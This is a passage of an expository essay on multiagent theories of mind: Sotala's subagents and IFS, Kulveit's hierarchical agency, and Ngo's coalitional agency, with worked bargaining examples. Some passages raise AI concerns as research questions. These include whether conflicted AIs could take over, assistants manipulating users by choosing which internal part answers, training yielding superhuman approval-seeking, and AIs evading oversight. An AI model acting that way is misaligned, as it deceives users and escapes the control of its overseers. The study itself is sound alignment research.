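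Habits are another reason. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, but the person may only have read about the health risks, which lie far in the future. Sotala thinks the brain falls back on what has worked before when the benefits of a change are uncertain. Stress strengthens this tendency. In research he quotes, rats under chronic stress became insensitive to changes in the value of what their actions produced.

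Sotala compares the contest to an expected-utility calculation, in which each bid combines a probability with a weight for the concern behind it. Suppose the robot's planner is 90% sure that cooking dinner will please its owner, and this concern has a weight of 1. A protector estimates a 20% chance of a burn, and its concern has a weight of 10. The bid for cooking is 0.9 and the bid against it is 2, so the robot doesn't cook. A single agent that maximizes expected utility would make the same choice if it used the same probabilities and assigned a utility of 1 to pleasing the owner and −10 to a burn. If the weights never changed, we wouldn't need subagents to predict this robot's behavior.

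But Sotala thinks the weights depend on the situation. Suppose the protector's weight is 2 when the robot is in another room and 10 when it is at the stove. In the other room, the bid against cooking is then 0.4, so the robot sets off to make dinner. At the stove, the bid rises to 2 and the robot turns back. The man with the alarm clock could reverse himself in the same way if the subagent that wants sleep has little weight in the evening and a lot at six in the morning.

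As with wealth in Wentworth's market, we can't just infer the weights from what the man does. If we did, whatever he does would by definition be what his mind as a whole judged best, and he could never make a mistake. We can use Sotala's claim about stress as a partial test. If lying in has become a habit, the man should do it more often in stressful weeks, even when he has slept just as much.

### Strong enough to block

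In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, Sotala suggested that some subagents may be strong enough to block a decision. He admitted that this was "a little handwavy and metaphorical", and said the same of the concept of a subagent.

His voting rules allow a more exact estimate. Suppose again that an intention must stay in the workspace for three steps, and that a manager votes for distractions. If the manager has 10% of the votes, the person will act after a little under four steps on average. With 50% of the votes, the average wait is 14 steps, and with 90% it is about 1,110. If the opportunity lasts for only 20 steps, a manager with 90% of the votes will block it more than 98% of the time. The manager then has nearly a veto, but only on matters where it has that many votes.

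A mind that works this way lacks the protection against money pumps that Wentworth's committee has. If the subagent that prefers mushroom pizza wins this evening and the one that prefers pepperoni wins tomorrow, the person might pay to swap pepperoni for mushroom and then pay to swap back.

### Changing a part's mind

Sotala thinks that subagents can come to agree once the memory or prediction behind a conflict enters the workspace. He suggests that this happens when someone talks to a friend about a painful memory or has a conversation with a part of themselves. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), Sotala works through a case from an IFS book about a client with a "confuser", a part that distracts them from unpleasant thoughts.

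Sotala thinks the confuser is a learned response, not a sentient being in the client's brain who wants to confuse them. He supposes that the client once happened to become confused while uncomfortable, and that the confusion pushed the discomfort out of the workspace. Some learning system registered the relief, and the brain began using confusion to relieve discomfort. When the therapist asks to talk to the confuser, the client retrieves the learned prediction that confusion will help. Other systems can then compare this prediction with their information about dealing with discomfort, and the brain may stop triggering the confusion. Sotala says he doesn't fully understand this last step.

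One possible mechanism is *memory reconsolidation*, in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to change. *Sequence introduction* describes a book by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley, *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, which explains effective therapy as a way of updating beliefs through reconsolidation. In the best known experiments, researchers taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Later they played the tone again and gave the rats a drug that interferes with memory storage. The rats became less afraid of the tone, but the drug had no such effect if the researchers gave it without playing the tone first.

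These experiments support the idea that recall can make a memory changeable, but they don't show that a sympathetic conversation changes a memory the way a drug does in a rat's brain, or that the memory belongs to anything like a subagent. In the discussion of Sotala's post on akrasia, a reader who recommended the book warned that its authors are arguing for their own therapy. Another reader suggested that a rabbit that once nearly died in an open field might lose its fear by crossing safe fields, without reinterpreting the original memory. The client with the confuser could improve this way too.

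### Trials of the therapy

In 2019 Sotala noted that there was conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence for IFS apart from a few pilot studies. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) have since tested an IFS-based programme in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. They randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, 30 to the IFS programme and 30 to a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual sessions, one every two weeks.

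Symptoms, measured in a standard interview by a clinician, fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between the two. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them. According to IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the institute's non-profit partner paid for the trial and professionals with IFS training took part, although the research team worked independently.

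Both programmes involved the same number of sessions, so comparing them is a fair test of whether working with parts adds anything to the attention and support that patients get from any such programme. The researchers found no sign that it does, at least for symptoms. But the trial was small. With two groups of 30, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage. The trial also had no untreated group, so we can't tell how many patients would have improved anyway.

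Even if IFS had clearly succeeded, this would have been weak evidence about subagents, because patients might benefit from picturing and comforting a frightened child even if nothing in the brain corresponds to the child. To test Sotala's model, researchers would need to use a person's supposed managers and exiles to predict which situations the person will avoid, then check whether the avoidance stops after the person has worked on a particular memory.

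### How literal are the parts?

By 2022 Sotala considered parts more than a metaphor but less literal than IFS books suggest. He describes them as "clusters of beliefs and emotions and values" that become active at different times. He thinks a "child part" is, in some sense, really a child. If the client with the confuser learned the trick at six, the brain may have stored a partial snapshot of its state at that age, along with other feelings and ways of thinking from the time. A year later, he wrote that he had added details to this model but still agreed with it overall.

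One critic of the series objected that dividing a person into smaller people explains nothing, and that Sotala could describe the same learned rules without mentioning parts. Sotala replied that he had written several thousand words describing a version of IFS without any small people in it. His subagents are closer to simple learning programs that send objects to the workspace and adjust according to the results. This answers the charge that he explains people in terms of people, but we might still ask whether the word "subagent" adds anything to the rules.

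Another reader proposed that a single program might be acting on many conflicting beliefs and goals, so that each apparent subagent is only the program acting on one of those beliefs. Sotala found this very plausible but didn't know how to test it against the alternative, so he left that part of the model undefined. His definition of subagents on the AI Alignment Forum allows for both possibilities, since he writes that we can also view the parts as different sets of beliefs that the same system accesses one at a time. The model is therefore mainly a claim about behaviour and what enters consciousness, rather than about how the brain is physically divided.

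A different objection is that the therapy produces the parts. *What Is Going On In IFS?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how a client who looks for the part that is sabotaging a relationship is supposed to discover, not invent, a snake called Sabby who has been protecting them from heartbreak. A client who knows what the therapist is looking for may well find it, and it could come from suggestion even if it feels like a discovery.

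Something similar can happen outside therapy. Sotala cites a radio programme whose producers asked people to personify their addictions. One person described a voice called Stan who told them to smoke and have another glass of wine. Because the producers had asked for a character, this is weak evidence that Stan existed beforehand. Sotala thinks such characters may come from the mechanisms we use to imagine other people, so his model doesn't require Stan to have existed before the question, though it does require that the person was already conflicted about the wine.

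Sotala's main defence is that the description is useful. He says that IFS predicted things he had noticed in himself before he learned about the theory, and that treating a part as if it were a person makes the therapy more effective. Only the predictions bear on whether the parts are subagents in Dennett's sense, because comforting an imaginary six-year-old could help someone without helping us predict what they will do next. Those predictions are hard to assess, since Sotala himself judged whether his experiences matched them.

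### Would an AI have the same conflicts?

The series index, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, ends with a 2023 post about whether internal conflict would stop an AI from pursuing a single goal well enough to take over. Sotala suggests that many human conflicts come from social pressure. If other people punish someone for a belief or a desire, that person benefits from suppressing it in public and keeping it for safer occasions, and the result looks like two subagents in conflict. An AI trained for a single goal might not face this pressure, but one trained among competing agents might be nearly as conflicted as a person. So might a chatbot that has to give an acceptable answer to every question, even if its answers contradict each other.

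Sotala still expects any realistic mind to have specialized parts. A subsystem for designing nanotechnology and one for reasoning about people may overlap, but he thinks keeping them separate is more efficient than merging them. He also thinks such parts could be unified enough not to have contradictory goals. On this view, an AI could remain a collection of subagents and still pursue one goal as effectively as the single maximizer that Soares expects.

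## Jan Kulveit's predictive subagents and hierarchical agency

Sotala gives each subagent a concern, such as avoiding burns, and then asks how the concerns compete. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit uses active inference to try to explain where such concerns come from. In active inference, a goal is a prediction that the brain acts to fulfil. Kulveit presents the model as a best guess, warns that he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience, and trusts the research questions it suggests more than its details.

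### How a prediction becomes a motive

Kulveit supposes that the brain's hierarchy of predictions contains subprograms that each track one variable, predict a desirable value for it, and signal an error when the actual value differs. During a meeting that runs through lunch, for example, a hunger subprogram predicts a full stomach, and its error grows until the person eats. A status subprogram predicts that colleagues will think well of the person, which takes much more computation because it has to model those colleagues and what they think of each other. Leaving the meeting to eat could reduce the hunger subprogram's error but increase the status subprogram's.

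In Kulveit's model, emotions depend on bodily responses. When someone recognizes a lion, lower levels of the hierarchy release chemicals and change the state of the body. The person feels afraid when the brain senses these changes and combines them with its higher-level picture of the situation. Kulveit guesses that genes use such bodily responses to insert a reward signal into a brain that otherwise only predicts.

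In his interview with Filan, Kulveit suggests how this could have evolved. Simple animals already had control systems that kept their bodies in good condition. When a general-purpose predicting brain appeared, evolution could connect it to those older systems instead of specifying every desirable state in advance. DNA might hold enough information to make an animal seek food, mates and perhaps status, but not enough to specify a career. On this account, people end up with different ambitions mostly because they learn from different experiences. Someone who grew up in an unstable place, for example, learns different expectations about risk.

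### Beliefs that work like goals

We therefore can't cleanly separate what a person believes from what they want. Kulveit gives the example of someone whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may then act in ways that bring them about. Suppose a student's model gives her a 90% chance of failing an exam. Her surprise would be −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 if she failed and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if she passed. If she holds on to the prediction, she can keep her surprise low by not studying. An observer who sees that she isn't studying can't tell whether she wants to fail or only expects to.

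The standard discrete form of active inference doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because it keeps the preferred distribution C separate from the rest of the model. But Kulveit describes a brain whose evolved goals are deep inside the hierarchy and affect the world only through learned beliefs, some of which have come to work as goals themselves. There may be no well-defined way to extend such goals to unfamiliar circumstances. For example, if someone's wish for status depends on a model of what other people think, it may not determine any preferences about a world without other people.

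A reader objected in the discussion of the post that ordinary expected utility theory already has trouble separating beliefs from values, and cited Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks pieces of news. Suppose one person considers a good, a middling and a bad outcome equally likely and values them at 1, 0 and −1. A second person gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and values of 2/3, 0 and −2. Despite their different beliefs and values, the two people rank every piece of news about the outcome in the same order. For instance, both are indifferent between learning that the outcome will be middling and learning only that it won't be.

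Kulveit replied that the rotation creates a somewhat similar problem, but allows far fewer conversions between beliefs and values and leaves the structure of decisions intact. Even this limited ambiguity could matter to an AI that tries to keep a person's values while correcting their beliefs. If all three outcomes are in fact equally likely, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed middling outcome by the first person's values, but worse by the second person's. The AI would have to know which person it was serving, and it couldn't work that out from their preferences alone.

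### A prisoner's dilemma inside one person

The other consequence is that the whole mind need not have a utility function, even if each subagent does. Kulveit illustrates this with a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. He gives no payoffs, but we can build an example from the man with the alarm clock. One part of him wants to run and chooses when to set the alarm, and another wants to sleep and chooses whether to turn it off. In each cell, the running part's payoff comes first:

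| | He gets up | He turns the alarm off |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at seven | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alarm at five | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Setting the alarm for seven and getting up are the cooperative moves. If he sets it for five and turns it off, the result is bad for both parts, because his sleep is interrupted and he is unlikely to run.

Suppose each part copies what the other did the day before, and the sleeping part begins by turning off a seven o'clock alarm. On the second day the man gets up at five. On the third he turns off a seven o'clock alarm again, and the two outcomes keep alternating. Each part averages 2.5, less than the 3 each would get from a run at seven every day.

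The same four outcomes are available every day. A single maximizer with fixed utilities for them would alternate like this only if it were indifferent between the lie-in and the five o'clock run, and liked the seven o'clock run no better than either. A small bonus for getting up at five, such as better coffee, would then break the tie, and the maximizer would get up at five every day. The man's two parts would keep alternating, because each responds only to the other's last move. AI Impacts pointed out that any history of behaviour can be ranked first by assigning utilities to whole histories. We could do this for the man's month of alternation, but only after seeing the month.

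### When a mind looks like one maximizer

Kulveit expects people to behave more like expected-utility maximizers when one subagent is mainly in control and the decision doesn't depend on complicated modelling. So people should look more consistent in experiments on a narrow task than in decisions that engage very different subagents. They may also look consistent when their subagents bargain, trade or otherwise combine their preferences. If the man's two parts agreed on seven o'clock, an observer could say that he likes to run at seven. But Kulveit warns that the combined preferences may not last, just as the goals of Wentworth's market change when wealth moves from one member to another.

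He expects behaviour to depart furthest from this ideal when subagents are stuck in a *Nash equilibrium* without cooperation, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the running part always sets the alarm for five and the sleeping part always turns it off, neither can improve its payoff of 1 alone.

As evidence, Kulveit mentions that people seem fairly hard to exploit when they exchange money and shares, but trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. For example, someone might refuse an hour's overtime for $40, then drive an hour across town to save $10. If the two hours are equally unpleasant, working the overtime and skipping the drive would have left this person with the same free time and $30 more. But a single agent with limited time to think could make the same mistake, and Kulveit attributes most human biases to limits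 on computation. Inconsistent exchange rates are therefore weak evidence for subagents unless the rates change when a particular subagent gains or loses influence.

He also asks what would happen if researchers learned such a system of motives from a person and then applied a process that selects for consistent behaviour. He thinks the system might become more unified, perhaps because one subagent takes control and "wipes out the opposition". In Wentworth and Lorell's contract, by contrast, every subagent gains. In the alarm example, a contract would give the two parts 3 each, while a takeover by the running part would give it 5 and the sleeping part nothing. The man would get up consistently in both cases, so a test for consistency wouldn't distinguish them.

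### Four meanings of "aligned with a human"

If a person's parts disagree, it isn't obvious what an AI should do to be aligned with that person. Kulveit distinguishes four meanings, which we can apply to an assistant that controls the man's alarm:

| What the AI is aligned with | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| The outputs of his mind, without asking him | Sets the alarm in whatever way it expects him to approve of |
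| The outputs of his mind, including his answers to questions | Asks him when he wants to get up |
| His whole mind, including how its parts settle their conflicts | Uses a large amount of data about him to predict what he would want |
| What he wants the AI to do | Tries to do what he wants, and works out for itself what that means |

An assistant that relies on a person's approval gets feedback only from whichever part of the person wins an internal conflict. It may get no feedback, because a conflict can stop the person from expressing approval or disapproval.

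An assistant that asks questions can influence which part answers. At ten in the evening the man will probably ask for an early alarm, and at six in the morning he will ask for silence. The assistant therefore has a lot of power to manipulate him, even if all his answers are sincere. Kulveit adds that an assistant that never asks can gain the same power. If its actions affect the approval it receives later, it can choose actions that will get a reaction from a particular part.

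Predicting the whole mind creates different problems. A detailed enough prediction might amount to simulating a person, who could suffer. The AI might also work out what the man would want if he could think for much longer, but his parts might not all gain equally from the extra thought, so the balance between them could change. Even if they did gain equally, they might settle into a different equilibrium. For example, two parts that could see further ahead might stop copying each other's last move and agree on seven o'clock.

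The last meaning leaves much of the work to the AI. Kulveit imagines that the AI might end up aligned with some part of the person in a self-consistent way, but he sees no guarantee that only one part would qualify. The running part and the sleeping part would each want to be the one the assistant listens to, so either arrangement could sustain itself. He also finds it much less clear how to check that a system is aligned in this sense.

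The choice matters for schemes such as *iterated distillation and amplification*, which builds a more capable AI in small steps. In each step, people use the current AI to do better work than they could alone, then train a new AI to reproduce that work. Kulveit thinks such a scheme could carry almost any property forward, as long as every step preserves it. If the property is the person's approval, the result could be an AI with superhuman skill at obtaining it.

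In many alignment proposals, the AI interacts only with the conscious, talking part of a person. Kulveit suspects that this part specializes in social rules and in justifying the person's behaviour to others, so an AI that learned from it might pick up society's norms and miss much of what the person values. Many individual preferences may also be preferences for fitting in. If someone orders whatever he thinks his four friends would approve of, an AI might learn more from watching all five people than from studying him alone.

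Kulveit later gave the name *self-unalignment problem* to the general difficulty of how an AI should align with a human who is not aligned with themselves. In 2018 he suggested that, other things being equal, it would be safer to align AI with people who have fewer internal conflicts. This helps only if those people resolved their conflicts in a way we would endorse, since a person can end a conflict by suppressing one side of it. The problem doesn't arise on questions where the subagents agree, and Kulveit expects them to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death.

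The reader who raised Jeffrey-Bolker rotation was more optimistic, and thought it would be a win if we could see the mind as a collection of agents with utility functions. An AI would then only need a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among them. But Soares and Wentworth had trouble with this division, because the members' utilities don't determine what is fair. Kulveit's subagents add another difficulty, since he thinks they care about abstract variables inside the brain rather than about people or objects. An AI would have to work out which events in the world count as status before it could give the status subprogram its fair share.

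### Does active inference predict one agent or many?

The same reader agreed that people don't behave like single agents, but denied that this follows from active inference. As the reader understood Karl Friston, almost any clump of matter will, under very general conditions, come to minimize free energy and so behave like an agent. If this is true of inanimate matter, it should also be true of a group of subagents. A theory based entirely on prediction error would then lead us to expect a unified agent, not the divided one Kulveit describes.

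Kulveit answered that the division comes from the fixed priors that evolution adds, such as "not being hungry". These become subagents when they start to interact, because each has something like a utility function, and some have enough computing power to model the others as competitors. He admitted that a purist would probably describe this as competition between predictive models and add no new concept.

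The disagreement depends on how the brain handles conflicting errors. Suppose one prior predicts that the man will get up at six, with precision 1, and another predicts eight, with precision 3. If the brain minimizes the precision-weighted sum of squared errors, he will aim to get up at half past seven, and an observer would see one agent with an intermediate goal. But if each prior controls some of his actions and reduces only its own error, one prior makes him set the alarm for six and the other makes him turn it off. Active inference as the reader described it suggests the first arrangement, while Kulveit needs the second. His appeal to limited computation makes the second more plausible, since parts without information about each other's errors can't minimize the total, but he doesn't show that the second arrangement follows.

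He also gave his confidence in each piece: 95% that perception works by prediction, 60% that active inference is a basic design principle of the brain, and 99% that limited computation is a key ingredient. He gave only 10% to Friston's explanation of goals being complete, and 80% to the view that connects active inference with multi-agent theories. A claim that includes active inference can't be more probable than active inference itself, so the 80% presumably applies only to the multi-agent part. Kulveit seems to have been surer that minds have subagents than that active inference explains them, which partly supports the reader's point.

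The reader then asked what active inference predicts that other theories don't. There are several ways to extend predictive processing to action, and at least one can reproduce expected-utility maximization exactly. Kulveit's boldest prediction was that people will tend to act in ways that prove their models right, even when this harms them. The reader agreed, but thought the tendency could have evolved because social animals benefit from appearing to be right.

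The reader proposed separating the two explanations by testing an animal that isn't social. An experimenter would give it false feedback that made it believe it was doing worse at a task than it was, then switch to accurate feedback. If the animal wants to confirm its predictions, its performance might at first drop to the level it had believed it was at. But its performance might also drop because it relaxed after learning it was doing well, so even this result would be hard to interpret.

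The reader also doubted that active inference could explain curiosity, and cited a paper by Ring and Orseau that compares an agent that seeks accurate predictions with one that seeks knowledge. The prediction-seeking agent eventually tries to remove all sources of novelty, while the knowledge-seeking agent keeps trying new things forever, as people more often do. This counts against versions of the theory that reward only accurate prediction, but less against those that use expected free energy, which includes an information-gain term.

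### The call for a theory of hierarchical agency

Kulveit later co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which studies systems made up of humans and AIs. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) gives hierarchical agency as one of three central examples of the group's work and illustrates it with a company and its employees. In December 2023, the group published a paper comparing large language models with active inference agents. Kulveit explained to Filan that a model in training resembles a brain that receives and predicts input but never acts. Once people use the model, its outputs change the world, but models at that time learned from those changes slowly or not at all.

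In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Kulveit describes the theory he would like to have. He is interested in systems where it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents. He has no satisfactory answer to what turns a collection of agents into a superagent. In practice he relies on Dennett's test, by which a corporation probably qualifies and a random crowd doesn't.

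His main claim is that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical formalism for such systems. A good formalism would be *scale-free*, meaning that it represents agents at every level with the same type of object. It would be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between layers or a superagent that gains agency while its subagents lose it. Its objects would represent intentions, including beliefs and goals.

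Voting models fail the first requirement. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the lower level consists of agents but the upper level doesn't. A contract between a company's departments may settle what the company will do, but it doesn't specify what the company believes, and it can't vote in an industry association.

Wentworth's committee model partly succeeds on this point. If we define an agent as a set of utility functions that must all approve any change, a single maximizer is a committee of one, and a committee of committees is a larger committee. But the definition doesn't include beliefs, and because every member has a veto, the superagent can never act at a subagent's expense.

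*Cartesian frames*, a formalism by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, do not adequately represent intention. A frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. For the man with the alarm clock, the rows might be running and sleeping, and the columns rain and sunshine. The table shows that he will get wet if he runs in the rain, but not how likely he thinks rain is or whether he minds getting wet. Kulveit therefore considers the formalism better suited to actions than to beliefs and goals.

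Active inference appeals to Kulveit because it tries to express everything as one type of object, roughly "beliefs". In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control also flow both up and down between levels. He wants each level to have its own beliefs, and goals about the other levels, as when a corporation wants more loyal employees. In active inference, the corporation's goal could be a prediction that its employees will stay, which it tries to make true by raising their pay. This is a reason to look for a theory of hierarchical agency in active inference, but using one type of object doesn't by itself explain when a group's predictions belong to the group rather than only to its members. Work on groups as single inferring agents addresses that question.

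Kulveit compares the current understanding of hierarchical agency with the time before game theory, when knowledge about conflict and cooperation was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling and ethics. Few people then would have expected mathematics to help with something as fuzzy as cooperation. He hopes a similar theory could one day express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. It seems to him that some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to find arrangements in which his different desires can trust the whole. An AI might face the same choice if training gives it one part that aims to be helpful and another that aims to be harmless, especially if the AI helps prepare the data for its own further training.

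One reader doubted that a mathematical theory was necessary and asked whether the main question was simply whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit replied that the top level need not be the most powerful, giving the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which is a superagent made of students but a very weak one. He also thought that a formal definition would hold up better as AI systems become more capable. Developers can train a model to be honest by using its own understanding of the word, but he expected this to give pathological results if training continues long enough, because that understanding may shift.

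Another reader warned against using the same rules at every level, since in physics large systems often follow different rules from their parts. This is a serious objection to a theory in which subagents and superagents interact in identical ways. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit's requirement that they be the same type of object, because a company and an employee could meet that requirement and still behave very differently.

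The conversation ends with the formal concepts still undeveloped. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 40 that includes Kulveit, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. A theory of hierarchical agency would help in studying these risks, because it should let us identify when a set of interacting AI systems has become an agent in its own right.

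### Two players who flip coins

A later review of *Hierarchical Agency* offers a small formal model of when a group has intentions. The reviewer isn't fully convinced that hierarchy is the right frame, but agrees that we need to know when we can treat a system of agents as one agent. If we can treat a person that way, alignment researchers might not have to worry about the person's parts.

In the model, an agent chooses a decision d from a set D, the world is in some state w from a set W, and a known process G gives the probability of each outcome o. We can ascribe intent to the agent if there are beliefs and a utility function u that make its actual decision the only best one. That is, its decision must be the unique maximum of

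E[u(o)], where w has probability ζ(w | d) and o has probability G(o | d, w)

Here ζ(w | d) is the probability that the agent assigns to state w if it makes decision d. The same definition applies to any group if we treat the members' decisions as one joint decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world.

Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, nothing else affects the outcome, and both choose to flip. To ascribe intent to player 1, we can suppose that player 1 wants the two results to match and has these beliefs:

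| Player 1's choice | What player 1 expects player 2 to choose | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Flip | Flip | 1/2 |

Flipping is the only best choice, so player 1 passes. Player 2 also passes, assuming they want the results to differ and expect player 1 to match any definite choice.

The pair, treated as one agent, has no other player to form beliefs about. When both players flip, each of the four results has a probability of 1/4, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. At least one result must have a utility as high as the average, and the pair could get that result for certain by choosing it directly. So no utility function makes flipping both coins the pair's only best joint decision, and we can't ascribe intent to the pair. If both players had chosen heads, we could ascribe intent to the pair by giving two heads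 a utility of 1 and every other result 0.

The model meets Kulveit's first requirement, since it applies one definition to individuals and groups, and it represents beliefs and goals. But it ascribes intent to individuals very easily, because we can make up beliefs to suit their behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. Player 1 meets the definition only because we assumed that player 2's choice depends on player 1's. If player 1 expected player 2 to behave the same way in every case, flipping the coin would be worth the average of choosing heads and choosing tails, so it could never be better than both.

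The result for the pair also depends on what we include in the world. Suppose a third person wins a prize from the pair by guessing both results, and is good at anticipating any definite choice. Flipping both coins could then be the pair's single best decision, because it cuts the guesser's chance of winning to one in four. The players behave as before, but now we can ascribe an intention to them jointly.

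The reviewer called the model "extremely simplistic" and thought that a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. The model also doesn't describe how a group and its members affect each other, so it can't yet represent the conflicts between layers that Kulveit wants to study. It does show that two agents with their own intentions don't necessarily form a third agent together.

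## Richard Ngo's coalitional agency

Kulveit asked for a theory that describes parts and wholes as the same type of object. Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher, has sketched one called *coalitional agency*. In this theory an agent is a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, most subagents are smaller coalitions, and the same principles apply to people, companies and countries. Ngo prefers "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that do three different things would be hierarchical but not scale-free, while coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions, as political ones contain factions and interest groups.

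### Goals that bargain

In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo begins with two opposing pressures on an agent's goals. An agent has reason to protect its present goals, because it will pursue them less if they change. But it also learns new concepts, and its old goals may not fit them. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven, but who then learns that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on increasingly convoluted guesses about what would be best if God existed after all.

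Ngo makes three assumptions about how agents settle this. First, we can treat goals as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. Second, the agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which bargains with the rest. Third, external incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

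A coalition like this changes its goals over time, but its later goals depend heavily on its initial ones. A simple goal can keep its influence among much more sophisticated ones if it gained that influence early, as Ngo thinks his childhood goals did. He contrasts this coalition with the maximizer that many alignment writers expect, which pursues a single goal that people would find worthless. He hopes to show that such a maximizer is the special case in which the coalition has broken down. He also suggests that human oversight could affect the bargaining among an AI's subagents even if the AI can evade that oversight. A subagent that shares people's goals might gain influence because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never does.

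Ngo concedes that all three assumptions are open to doubt. Binding agreements are a particular problem because nothing outside the agent enforces them. An agent may have good reason to break a promise made by an earlier, badly mistaken version of itself, and that earlier version may have known too little to predict whether later versions would keep it. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. If the man with the alarm clock ignores on Tuesday what he decided on Monday, he has less reason to trust any decision he makes about Wednesday. That gives him some incentive to get up, but he may value the sleep more.

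### Harsanyi's theorem and the cakes

In 2025 Ngo approached the theory from two directions, and the first begins with a group of expected-utility maximizers. If they form a coalition, what will it be like? The standard answer comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every member's preferences over lotteries meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so do the group's. Suppose too that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

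U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The proof relies on the group being indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's expected utility can therefore depend only on the list of its members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each member the average of their two expected utilities, and gives the group the average of its own two. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's must therefore preserve averages, so it has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

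Ngo objects that this leaves very few coalitions to choose from. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each has a utility equal to the number of cakes they get. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, every cake adds more to U when it goes to Alice, so she gets all ten. If Bob's weight is higher, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between every way of dividing the cakes, so a tiny incentive, such as one extra crumb for giving everything to Alice, can leave Bob with nothing.

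They could toss a coin for the cakes, but a group that insists on tossing for fairness is not an expected-utility maximizer. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so a maximizer can never prefer the toss to both results. The loser also has a strong incentive to back out.

### Why Garrabrant rejects independence

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on bargaining influenced Ngo, concludes that the independence condition is wrong. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness because of an earlier agreement, or even one they would have made if asked.

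A coalition that follows the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the members' expected gains, can violate independence. Suppose one option gives Alice nine cakes and Bob one, and another gives Alice one and Bob eight. The products are 9 and 8, so the coalition prefers the first. Now replace each option with a coin toss between it and a third option, which also gives Alice nine cakes and Bob one. The first toss still gives Alice nine and Bob one. The second gives Alice an average of 5 and Bob an average of 4.5, with a product of 22.5, so the coalition now prefers the second. Independence forbids this reversal because both options were mixed with the same third one.

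A defender of independence would ask what happens after the toss. If Alice wins nine cakes, the coalition compares a product of 9 with the 22.5 it would expect from another toss, and wants to toss again. It will keep wanting to toss again whenever either of them wins, unless it treats the first toss as binding. To do that, it has to count the chance Bob once had as a reason to leave him with one cake. Gustafsson and Thornley disagreed about the same thing in the case of the egg and the album. Garrabrant's position is attractive for coalitions, because their members often care about how they reached a decision, but it requires binding agreements, and Ngo hasn't yet shown what would make them binding.

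### I cut, you choose

A weighted sum also requires someone to know the members' utilities. In general the only way to learn them is to ask, and the members can lie. Suppose Alice and Bob are sharing ten cakes, and each values cakes at the square root of the number they get, so each extra cake matters less. With equal weights, the group gives them five each. If Alice claims that cakes are worth twice as much to her, she gets eight. Doubling her utilities doesn't change any of her own choices, so nobody could detect the lie by watching her.

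Ngo therefore thinks that maximizers who can't guarantee each other's honesty will want a procedure that is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each participant does best by being honest. His example is "I cut, you choose", a rule for sharing a cake. Alice cuts the cake into two pieces and Bob picks one, and neither has to tell the other anything. If she makes one piece bigger, he will take it, so she cuts the cake in half.

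The example works less well when the cake isn't uniform and Alice knows Bob's tastes. Suppose half of it is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice cuts the cake into pieces she considers equal, she gets half its value. She could instead put 51% of the chocolate on one plate and everything else on the other. Bob would take the first plate, and Alice would keep almost three quarters of the cake. So the rule guarantees each of them at least half by their own estimate, but Alice has a reason to cut equally only if she can't predict what Bob will choose. Subagents in the same mind probably could predict each other's choices, since Ngo expects them to share many facts and experiences.

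Most decisions aren't about cake, and Ngo doesn't expect a procedure this neat for all of them. He lists some simple candidates. Each subagent could have sole charge of one type of decision, a lottery could pick who decides, the subagents could vote between two options, or one subagent could choose which other subagent to put in charge. A coalition could also use different methods for different decisions. To settle on a procedure, the subagents would bargain over the procedures themselves instead of over outcomes, because nobody can foresee every situation in which they will have to decide something. Ngo compares the possible agreements roughly as follows:

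| What the subagents agree on | Advantage | Disadvantage |
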